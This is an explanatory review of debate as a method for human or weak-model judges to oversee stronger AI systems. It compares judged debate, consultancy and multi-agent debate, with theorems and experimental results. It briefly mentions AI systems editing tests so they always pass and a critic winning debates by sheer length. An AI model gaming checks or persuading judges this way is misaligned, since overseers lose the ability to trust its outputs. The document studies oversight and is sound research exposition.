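# What AI debaters must share for debate to improve a human judge's accuracy

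## What debate as oversight is, and what debaters can pass to a judge

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on questions they cannot settle unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. The judge can know far less about the subject than the debaters, but has to get something from them that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. This could range from a bare answer to a step-by-step argument.

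Much of what people now ask AI systems to do is harder to check than a sum or a program that comes with tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The instructions are loose, many decisions have several plausible answers, and some requirements go unstated, such as the rule against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper and code directly. Bad judgments do further harm when developers train the system on them. In slightly misconfigured programming environments, for example, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass. Researchers call the general problem of supervising AI on work that is hard to judge scalable oversight.

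### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set up debate as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as it can. After training, the agents can answer questions without debating.

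The proposal's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent concedes because it sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument, not a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali. The proposal relies on skilled opponents to make that line the decisive one, since an agent with a better objection would have raised it.

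The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the honest debater has the advantage, and training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. Irving and his co-authors treated this as an empirical claim and gave several reasons it might be false. A judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the debaters say. A debate may depend on concepts the judge does not understand. And some conclusions depend on combining many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows a single line of argument.

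In their one experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents debate which handwritten digit an image showed, with no humans or language involved. Both agents saw the image, and one claimed the true digit while the other claimed a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the agents chose to reveal, one at a time. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Given six pixels from a debate, it sided with the honest agent on 88.9 per cent of images, counting an image only if the honest agent beat all nine possible false claims. That figure fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest agent did not have to name a digit in advance and could change its claim as pixels were revealed. The agents could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues make this a general condition for debate, since nobody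 can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the judge never gets to see the coin.

Full-scale training on debates between language models is recent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The model played both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged the debate. For example, if six of eight samples from the judge sided with the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for training with the same judge and no critic, and the judge remained reliable for longer. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length rather than by informing the judge better.

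### Judged debate and multi-agent debate

Multi-agent debate is a different procedure with a similar name. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* as a way to get better answers out of existing models. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's responses and revise their own for a few rounds. A majority vote usually settles the final answer. The copies don't have to defend a side and aren't rewarded for winning, and there is normally no separate judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish this procedure from debate before a judge. The distinction matters because results about one are easily misapplied to the other. For example, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that debate alone does not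 improve expected correctness, but their proof applies to agents who update on one another's answers, not to a judge who reads a quotation or checks a calculation.

The boundary is a little blurred in practice. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that a judge evaluates the arguments in 13.4 per cent of multi-agent systems. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know who makes the final decision and what that person or model has seen.

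### Consultancy, and who chooses the side

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, a version of debate with only one debater, to test whether a second debater adds anything. An adviser argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The adviser must defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The design imitates a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones and the system learns only to sound right.

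The even split has a large effect on the score, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right exactly half of the time, however much the consultant knew. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore qualifies the common finding that judges do better with debate than with consultancy, stating that it holds when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

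Instead of assigning each speaker an answer to defend, experimenters can use open roles, in which at least one speaker chooses. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared assigned and open roles, using large language models (LLMs) in every role. On questions about an article that the consultant could read, the consultant chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, so the credulous judge who scores 50 per cent under assigned consultancy would score 88 per cent under open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy as a baseline because it does not make the adviser defend answers it would reject. But in the 2024 experiments, judges found open consultants about as convincing when they were wrong as when they were right. A high score under open consultancy therefore mostly reflects how often the consultant is right, and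 is little evidence that the judge can tell when it is wrong.

In the original proposal, both debaters chose which answer to defend, so they could give the same answer and neither had to lie. Most later experiments assign the sides, so one debater always argues for the wrong answer. Kenton's group also tried letting one debater pick its answer and requiring the other to oppose it. Elasky's group let the critic agree with the answer under review.

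### From a bare verdict to an argument in steps

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 100. Alice says 25, which is right. Bob says 26, because he counted 91 as a prime. The judge knows what a prime is but has no time to check every number.

The least the debaters can share is a verdict, which is an answer without any support. For example, Alice says "25" and Bob says "26". If they chose their answers freely, the judge learns at least that two capable systems disagree. If an experimenter assigned the answers, the judge learns nothing, because the debaters would have given the same two answers whatever the truth was.

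Each could add a confidence value, a number for how likely the verdict is to be right. Alice might say 90 per cent and Bob 70. A verdict without reasons is a signal, with or without a confidence value. People also convey confidence by tone and expression, but *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that language models can only state it. The judge then has to know how far to trust the statement. Confidence values are calibrated when they match how often the speaker is right, so that answers given at 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. Calibrated values can still be uninformative. For example, a speaker who always says 50 per cent on a balanced test with two options per question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the judge.

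Current models are often not even well calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its stated chances averaged 61.7 per cent, but it settled only 10.3 per cent of the problems. Selecting problems by the model's own estimates favours those where it overestimates its chances, so the gap might be narrower on problems someone else picked. The estimates were still somewhat informative, because the model tended to give higher chances to the problems it settled. A judge also can't assume that a stronger model states better probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

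A reason is anything offered in support of a verdict that the judge can weigh or check. For example, Alice might say that Bob has probably counted 91, which looks prime but isn't. Research on human groups makes the same distinction between "aggregating numbers" and "sharing reasons". In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), seven simple rules for combining people's estimates did not explain how accurate groups became after their members talked.

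Some reasons come with evidence that the judge can check without trusting the debater. If a debater says that 91 is 7 times 13, for example, the judge can do the multiplication. Many debate experiments use a hidden-text setting, in which the debaters can read a story and the judge sees only what they quote from it. The checkable evidence in this setting is a verbatim quotation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used software that marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text and as unverified if it did not. A verified mark guarantees that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater takes them to mean.

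Even good evidence may not change the verdict. Bob can grant that 91 is 7 times 13 and reply that he never counted it. An argument in steps prevents this, and Irving and colleagues describe one for this kind of question. Bob has to split his total, and he claims 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Alice accepts the 15 and disputes the 11. Bob splits again, into 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Alice disputes the 5. By the sixth split they are arguing about 91 alone. The judge has added a few small numbers and checked whether one number is prime. Bob has committed to a count at every stage, much as the liar in the digit experiment committed to a false digit in advance. Doubling the range adds only about one more split, so the method works for ranges too large for any judge to count through.

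### What counts as a gain

Whether debate raises accuracy depends on what the judge's score is compared with. The simplest baseline is the judge answering without debaters. In the hidden-text setting, Khan and colleagues distinguish two such baselines: the naive judge, who sees only the question and the possible answers, and the expert judge, who reads the full text. A score above the naive judge's shows that the debaters conveyed something useful, and the remaining gap to the expert's shows how much they did not convey. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, judges of debates on such questions were generally more accurate than the same judges answering alone without the article, but less accurate than those judges answering alone with it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' answers after the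 debate with the same judges' answers before it.

When several agents answer a question, their average accuracy is what to expect from asking one of them at random. A vote on their first answers uses every agent but allows no discussion, so comparing debate with the vote shows what discussion adds. A stricter standard is the accuracy of somebody who makes the best possible use of the answers, knowing how reliable each agent is and weighting its answer accordingly. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions independently, one of them right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent. The agents' average accuracy is 70 per cent and a majority vote is right about 79 per cent of the time, but somebody who knew their records would always follow the best agent and be right 90 per cent of the time. A procedure that scored 85 per cent would beat the vote but still fall short of the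 best use of the answers. Comparing debate with consultancy, where a lone advocate argues to the judge, shows what an opponent adds, though the consultancy score depends heavily on who picks the advocate's side.

One result can be a gain on one of these measures and a loss on another. Choi and colleagues ran two rounds of multi-agent debate among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

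| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy after debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single agent | 72.1% | 73.8% | +1.7 points |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 73.8% | −3.1 points |

The loss in the second line comes entirely from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and debate scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, the vote and debate scored almost the same. With a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the vote still leads by about two and a half points when arithmetic is left out.

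## Agents that see only each other's answers

In the simplest form of multi-agent debate, agents see only each other's answers before they answer again. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this exchange does not change an agent's chance of being right, on average. The theorem depends a good deal on how the agents revise their answers, and it is easy to overinterpret.

### Beliefs as counts

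In the model, every agent holds a positive number, or count, for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer. An agent with counts of 30 and 20 has the same belief, but a few new observations hardly change it.

To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities that sum to one from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts, then draws an answer using those probabilities. The randomness imitates a language model, which may give different answers to the same question. Averaged over both draws, the chance of each answer is its count divided by the total, so an agent's belief in the right answer is also its probability of giving that answer.

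After each round the agent adds the answers it has seen, including its own, to its counts. If four agents said A and one said B, it adds 4 to its count for A and 1 to its count for B. Choi and colleagues note the similarity to Pólya's urn. An urn holds three white balls and two black ones, and somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of white balls changes as balls are added, and early shifts tend to persist, but its expected value stays at three fifths after any number of draws.

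### Voting helps, exchanging answers does not

Theorem 1 covers a vote on the first answers, before any exchange. The agents start with identical counts, answer independently, and are more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer. Write N for the number of agents, K for the number of possible answers, and Δ for the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of its closest rival. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote picks the right answer with probability at least

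1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

This bound approaches 1 as N grows. If agents give the right answer only 30 per cent of the time but give every other answer less often, a large enough group will choose the right one. But if a wrong answer is the most likely, adding agents makes the group more likely to be wrong. The bound is loose for small groups. For agents with counts of 3 and 2, Δ is 0.2 and the theorem applies only above 50 agents. With 500 agents, it guarantees that the group chooses the right answer at least 99 per cent of the time.

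Theorem 2 covers the exchange. Suppose an agent's counts total S and its belief in the right answer is p, so its count for the right answer is pS. It reads n answers, including its own. The theorem assumes that the beliefs of the agents who gave those answers also average p, so the expected number of right answers among the n is np. When the agent adds the answers to its counts, its total always rises to S + n, and its expected count for the right answer becomes pS + np. Its expected new belief is therefore (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p. Under this condition, the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value always equals its present value.

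In an example with five agents who all see one another's answers, each agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. A majority vote on their first answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time. Each agent then adds the five first answers to its counts. On average three of those answers are right, which would make the counts 6 and 4 and leave the belief at 0.6. But in any one run, all five agents add the same answers. If only one was right, every agent now holds counts of 4 and 6 and is more likely to be wrong than right, and if all five were right, every agent holds 8 and 2. The second answers are therefore correlated, and a majority vote on them is right only 66.7 per cent of the time. After another exchange, the vote is right 66.2 per cent of the time. Each individual agent is right 60 per cent of the time throughout.

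The condition holds for identical agents who all see each other, but it can fail when agents see only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, each starting with counts of 1 and 1. If only the agent at one end answers correctly, the beliefs along the line become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent sees all three agents, whose beliefs average 0.383, so its expected belief in the next round is slightly below 0.4. But rearranging the network can't produce a gain for agents who start out alike, because every expected new belief is a weighted average of expected old ones, which all begin equal.

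When agents differ, some can gain from reading each other's answers, but usually others lose. Suppose one agent has counts of 9 and 1, another has 6 and 4, and they read each other's answers. The stronger agent's expected belief falls from 0.9 to 0.875 and the weaker one's rises from 0.6 to 0.625, so the average stays at 0.75. If the stronger agent had counts of 90 and 10 and the weaker one 3 and 2, the average would rise to 0.77, because the stronger agent's belief would barely change. Bare answers can therefore raise average accuracy when the agents who are most often right are also the hardest to sway, which is one reason to attach confidence values to answers.

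### How much depends on the update rule

Agents in this model treat the others' answers as evidence of how often agents like themselves give each answer, not of which answer is right. This is odd, because an agent that adopted the majority of the five first answers, without reading any reasons, would be right 68.3 per cent of the time instead of 60.

*Making Consensus Tractable* (2010) analyses a committee whose members each have private evidence about which alternative is better. They vote repeatedly, see only one another's votes, and update by Bayes' rule. Each round of voting raises the probability that a given member votes for the better alternative, and as the committee grows, that probability approaches 1 by the second round. If the members shared their private evidence, they would reach the best answer immediately. Seeing only others' verdicts can therefore make individuals more accurate,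 provided they know how reliable those verdicts are.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, regard the theorem as compatible with a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues, despite an apparent conflict. Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a vote on the first answers. In their model, agents infer an underlying concept from one another's whole responses, and at least one first response must fit the true concept better than it fits any false one. Such a response is closer to a reason than to a bare verdict, since it lets a reader tell right from wrong. The two results do seem compatible, because debate gives no average gain to identical agents who count answers but can help agents who recognise a good response.

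Choi's two theorems support only fairly narrow conclusions. When agents start out alike and revise by adding up answers, exchanging only answers does not raise their expected individual accuracy. Voting on independent answers makes the group more accurate than its members, as long as the right answer is the one they are most likely to give.

### The experiments on language models

Choi and colleagues used seven benchmarks: arithmetic, school mathematics problems, professional medicine, formal logic, two tests of common sense, and a test of which of two chatbot replies people preferred. In the main version of debate, each of the five agents read every other agent's response. The table extends the averages given earlier to longer debates and a second model.

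| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The plain vote had the best average with both models, and longer debates did worse. By the fifth round, the Qwen group was less accurate than a single agent. A centralised version, in which one agent combined the others' responses each round, scored below the single agent with both models at every length tried. Voting and debate scored closer together on other models. For example, three copies of GPT-4 answered 87.2 per cent of questions correctly on one common-sense benchmark by voting and 87.9 per cent after a round of debate. Debate beat the vote in a few cases, such as when Qwen agents played a doctor, a psychologist and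 other characters on the medical questions (84.2 per cent after two rounds, against 82.4 for the vote).

The researchers also tested two changes meant to steer agents towards correct answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it copied the majority 30 per cent of the time. After five rounds, these Qwen groups averaged 75.2 and 75.8 per cent, compared with 70.8 for an unmodified run. Both versions clearly improved on ordinary debate but still scored below the plain vote, so the changes mostly recovered accuracy that the discussion had lost.

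In another version, the answer key was used to make any agent that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9 per cent. Choi and colleagues present this as an upper bound on what a bias towards correct answers could achieve, since nobody has the key in practice. It is weak evidence about communication, though, because agents can also improve by retrying alone. An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time would reach 84 per cent if it got one independent retry whenever it was wrong, without reading any other agent's answer.

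Whether voting or debate scores higher can depend on how the software finds the final answer in a response. Choi and colleagues told agents to put the answer in curly brackets. On the school mathematics problems, the Qwen group then scored 94.0 per cent by voting and 88.7 after debate. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original study of multi-agent debate, the group scored 67.0 per cent by voting and 75.3 after debate. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from tidier formatting.

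It is also unclear whether individual accuracy stayed level. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen agents changed by about a point or less on four of the benchmarks, as the theorem would suggest, but it fell by almost nine points on formal logic and by between four and five on both arithmetic and school mathematics. Single Qwen agents got 81.4 per cent of the arithmetic questions right on their own, but agents in the debate averaged only 54.0 per cent in round one. Just counting each other's answers wouldn't lower the agents' average accuracy by 27 points, so something else about reading the other responses, or about the longer prompt, seems to have made them worse at arithmetic.

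Each agent in these experiments received the others' full responses, including their reasoning, with an instruction to use them carefully as additional advice. The theorem covers agents who exchange only answers. Choi and colleagues suggest that the counts could represent groups of similar arguments rather than identical answers, but an argument would then gain weight from the number of agents who made a similar one, regardless of its quality. If accuracy stayed flat when agents saw full responses, that would show that these models made little use of the reasons, but it wouldn't test what happens when agents see only answers.

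### Separating answers from reasons

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three separate conditions: reconsidering without seeing anything new, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

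| What each agent saw before its final answer | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers) | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Only a request to reconsider | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| The others' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% |

More than half of the improvement in individual agents' accuracy came from reconsidering alone. Seeing the other agents' answers without their reasoning added 2.3 points, and seeing the reasoning added 1.4 more. Reconsidering also raised the accuracy of the majority vote by about a point, but seeing the others' answers or reasoning did not raise it further. Compared with reconsidering alone, seeing full reasoning corrected 107 wrong majority votes but made 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57 per cent more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

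The gain from bare answers doesn't contradict the martingale theorem, because GPT-4o need not update as the theorem's agents do. It appears to lean towards the majority. When Hao and colleagues made up the answers of four other agents, GPT-4o was right 5.6 per cent of the time if none of the four was right, 14.0 per cent if one was, 61.2 per cent if two were and 89.2 per cent if three were. Following the majority makes individual agents more accurate whenever the majority is more accurate than they are, but it doesn't improve the majority's own accuracy. Among agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it after reconsidering, 49.2 per cent had no other agent with the right answer to follow.

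Exchanging reasons can also make agents less accurate. In a further test on cases chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to sway, it accepted another agent's wrong answer 64.4 per cent of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87.0 per cent when the answer came with a plausible but false explanation. Two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, were harder to sway, but they too accepted wrong answers more often when given an explanation. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) likewise reports that groups sometimes did worse after exchanging reasons than they would have done by voting at once, and that this always happened on CommonsenseQA. Choi and colleagues used the same benchmark and found that two rounds of debate did better than the vote for Qwen (85.7 per cent against 83.0) but worse for Llama (72.7 against 78.0).

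Models can improve their numerical estimates by seeing each other's answers, even if they don't know whose is closest. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) gave small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google photographs of a jar and asked how many plastic disks it held. When each model saw only the other two models' estimates, its second estimate was better than its first. If one model guesses 100 and another 200, and the truth is 150, both improve by moving towards the middle. Models choosing between fixed answers A and B can't improve this way, because there is no halfway point between them.

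The models improved more when they could talk, even in messages that averaged seven words. Averaging three first estimates gave a squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, while the estimates that groups agreed on after talking had an error of 0.164. But groups made up of copies of one model gained nothing from deliberating. This fits the other evidence here, since Choi's and Hao's groups were mostly or entirely copies.

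### When agents add their own critique

In Hao's experiment, 37 per cent of the answers on disputed questions changed when an agent merely reconsidered, so agents evidently do more than add up what they read. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, describe this as a pull towards an agent's own underlying belief, or hidden anchor. They had groups of three language models diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms, with each model reading one neighbour's ranked diagnoses and probabilities. Under the standard models of opinion dynamics, in which people move towards the average of the opinions around them, no agent could become more confident in the right diagnosis than the most confident agent was at the start, but some did. Including a hidden anchor for each agent improved predictions of new runs with Llama 3.1 70B but worsened them with gpt-oss-20b, so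 only some models show this pull.

Such a rise wouldn't refute the martingale theorem, because the theorem only rules out a rise on average. In the example with counts of 3 and 2, all five agents end the first exchange with a belief of 0.7 or 0.8 about a third of the time. A rise on average requires something beyond the agents' answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend Choi's model to allow for it. After reading the other responses, an agent forms a private critique and adds it to its counts together with the answers it has seen. Say the critique adds m counts in all. If it divided them in the same proportions as the agent's existing belief, p, then mp of them would go to the right answer and nothing would change on average. Liu and colleagues define the critique's advantage, δ, as the expected number of counts it gives to the right answer minus mp.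 Keeping Choi's condition on the neighbours' beliefs, they prove that

expected new belief = p + δ/(S + m + wn),

where S is the agent's old total, n is the number of answers it reads and w is the weight it puts on each. If δ is zero, the belief is a martingale again. If δ is positive, the belief drifts upwards.

In the earlier example of five agents with counts of 3 and 2, suppose each agent's critique adds five counts, the same as the number of answers the agent reads. If on average four of those five go to the right answer, δ is 4 − 3 = 1 and the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.667. If the critique is no better than the agent's first attempt, on average three of the five go to the right answer and the expected belief stays at 0.6. If the critique is no better than a coin toss, the expected belief falls to 0.567.

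The gain from each round shrinks because each new critique adds a smaller share of the total counts. Liu and colleagues show that even with a constant advantage, their lower bound on the total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the example, the advantage also shrinks, because a critique that gives four fifths of its counts to the right answer raises the belief less as the belief approaches 0.8.

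Discussion also makes the agents' answers more correlated, which weakens the final vote. In Liu and colleagues' bound on the vote's error, N agents count as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their answers. In the original example, without any critique, the correlation after one exchange is 0.05, so five agents count as about 4.2. Liu and colleagues use both effects to explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

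The extension is useful bookkeeping, but its result follows mostly from the assumption that a critique favours the truth more than the agent already did. When that holds, the agent's belief moves towards the truth. Whether it holds for real critiques is an empirical question. The theorem also doesn't require the advantage to come from anything the other agents said. An agent that thinks again and catches its own mistake has a positive δ too, and Hao's results suggest that much of the benefit of discussion may come from such self-correction.

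Liu and colleagues try to create the advantage by training. A model first writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, then reads two of them, often with conflicting answers, and gives a final answer. It receives +1 if that answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Models trained this way did better in multi-agent debate than models trained only to solve problems alone. The rewards depend on already knowing the correct answers, which a judge in a real debate would not.

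### What this means for a judge

There seems to be no published theorem giving the corresponding result for judged debate, where two debaters give bare verdicts and a judge must choose, but the simplest case is easy to work out. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the debaters choose their answers freely and independently, and each is right with the same probability. If they disagree, the first is as likely to be right as the second, so the judge should not change its belief. If one debater is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60, and they disagree, the odds in favour of the first are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or six to one, but only a judge who knows their records can use this.

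Bare verdicts are therefore less useful in a judged debate than in a vote. Voting works because more agents tend to choose the right answer than the wrong one. A debate has one speaker on each side, so the judge can't use the number of agents behind each answer as evidence.

The nearest formal statement concerns agents who cooperate. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, study a final decision-maker who relies on agents with different pieces of evidence. In one example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. If both connectors are equally likely in each case, each agent can honestly say only that there is a 50 per cent chance of a match. Together, those reports don't help the decision-maker tell whether the connectors match, although the two facts behind them would settle it. In a fuller version with several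 product specifications, the best available rule for combining exact probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. But when the agents had independent sensor readings of the same machine, their probabilities were enough to recover everything the readings implied.

Other writers draw a broader conclusion from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which processing a message cannot add information about its source. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies it to messages between agents. A message can't contain more information about the right answer than the context it was written from. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, similarly argues that when debaters only transform one another's outputs, each round retains, in expectation, no more information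 about the original evidence than the round before. Shin directs this argument at proposals to use debate for oversight. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) responds to both Shin's argument and the martingale theorem by giving agents different evidence from the start.

These arguments limit what a group can learn beyond the information its members started with, not what a judge can learn from debaters who know more. In the hidden-text setting, for example, the judge can learn from a quotation that the debaters have already read. The inequality also doesn't account for the effort of working things out. The factors of a large number add no information to the number, in the technical sense, but a judge who couldn't have found them can check them by multiplying. Shin's measurements are also mostly of whether the evidence supports the agents' stated reasoning, which is different from whether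 a judge reaches the right answer.

A judge who is given an argument may still treat it as only a verdict. Elasky and colleagues tested debates about code and logic problems in which a critic challenged a proposed answer before a weaker judge. In two pairings of models, debate brought no improvement. The critics in those pairings were about as good as the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges took the critic's disagreement as testimony rather than as a claim to check. Those judges also verified the answer far less often, by tens of percentage points, once a critic joined the debate.

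## Agents that also see each other's confidence

A majority vote gives every agent the same weight, even if one is far more reliable than the rest. In the earlier example, three independent agents are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. Their majority vote is right 79.2 per cent of the time, which is less often than the first agent alone. If each agent said how likely it was to be right, the group could tell which one to follow without knowing any agent's record.

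### Weighting answers by confidence

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a rule that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. An agent who is right with probability p gets the weight

w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of its odds of being right. The group adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. In the example the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first agent prevails even when the other two oppose it. It would also prevail against five such agents, but not against six.

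No other rule is right more often, provided that the agents' errors are independent and the group knows each agent's true probability of being right. When agents state their own probabilities, the second condition means that they must be calibrated. The formula also assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand, which is easy to correct for.

Breaking either condition can lower the group's accuracy. Suppose one agent is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 80 per cent. The two together outweigh the one, and if all three are independent, the rule is right 92.8 per cent of the time. But if the two always give the same answer, perhaps because they are copies of one model, the rule still counts them twice and is right only 80 per cent of the time. As for calibration, suppose one of the 60 per cent agents in the first example claims to be 95 per cent sure. Its weight becomes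 2.94, more than the other two combined, and the group's accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 60. Overconfidence doesn't change the group's choice if it inflates every agent's log-odds by the same factor, because only the relative weights matter.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the same rule to language models and notes that when all agents are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a plain majority vote is the best rule. Copies of one model therefore gain nothing from weights based on their overall records, but they can gain from weights based on their confidence if it varies from question to question. Suppose each of five agents is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but half the time its chance of being right is 70 per cent and otherwise it is guessing, with a 50 per cent chance. A majority vote is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If each agent knows and reports which chance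 applies, the log-odds rule ignores the guesses and is right 73.7 per cent of the time, without any discussion between the agents.

### A belief that rises on average

Choi and colleagues proved that exchanging only answers leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* changes their model so that an agent who sees an answer adds the confidence that came with it, a number between 0 and 1, to its count for that answer, instead of always adding 1.

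The result depends on an assumption about that number. Suppose an agent is right with probability p and states confidence w. The assumption is that

E[w × 1(right)] / E[w] ≥ p,

where 1(right) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. In words, the share of the agent's confidence that falls on right answers is at least as large as the share of its answers that are right. This is the same as saying that confidence and correctness are not negatively correlated. If the agents are alike, all see one another, and the inequality is sometimes strict, the theorem states that the expected belief never falls from one round to the next and sometimes rises. Mathematicians call such a process a submartingale.

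The rise can be very small. Suppose the five agents above start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and state calibrated confidences of 0.7 or 0.5. Right answers make up 60 per cent of the answers and receive 61.7 per cent of the confidence. One exchange raises each agent's expected belief in the right answer from 60 per cent to only 60.6, because an answer given with 0.5 confidence is no better than a coin toss but still adds half a count. If agents gave those answers no weight and the others full weight, the expected belief would reach 63.2 per cent. The paper concludes that weighted debate can beat a majority vote in expectation, but its theorem only compares an agent's belief with that agent's own earlier belief. In this example, the accuracy of a majority vote on the first answers is well above both 60.6 and 63.2 per cent.

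The proof also has a gap, because one step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Under the assumption as written, the conclusion can fail. For example, if agents are right most often when they are either very sure or very unsure, and least often in between, confidence can correlate positively with correctness while the expected belief falls slightly. The result does hold in this model if the probability of being right never falls as confidence rises, which is close to how the paper describes the assumption in words.

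### Training models to state and use confidence

The experiments accompanying the theorem used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, debating for five rounds. The researchers first trained each model to state its confidence from 0 to 10, rewarding high values on right answers and low values on wrong ones. They then trained it to revise its answer after reading the other agents' reasoning, answers and confidence values. For some debates, the software also drew ten initial answers and kept five that included as many different answers as possible. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks.

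| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote on first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied first answers, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied first answers, training with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

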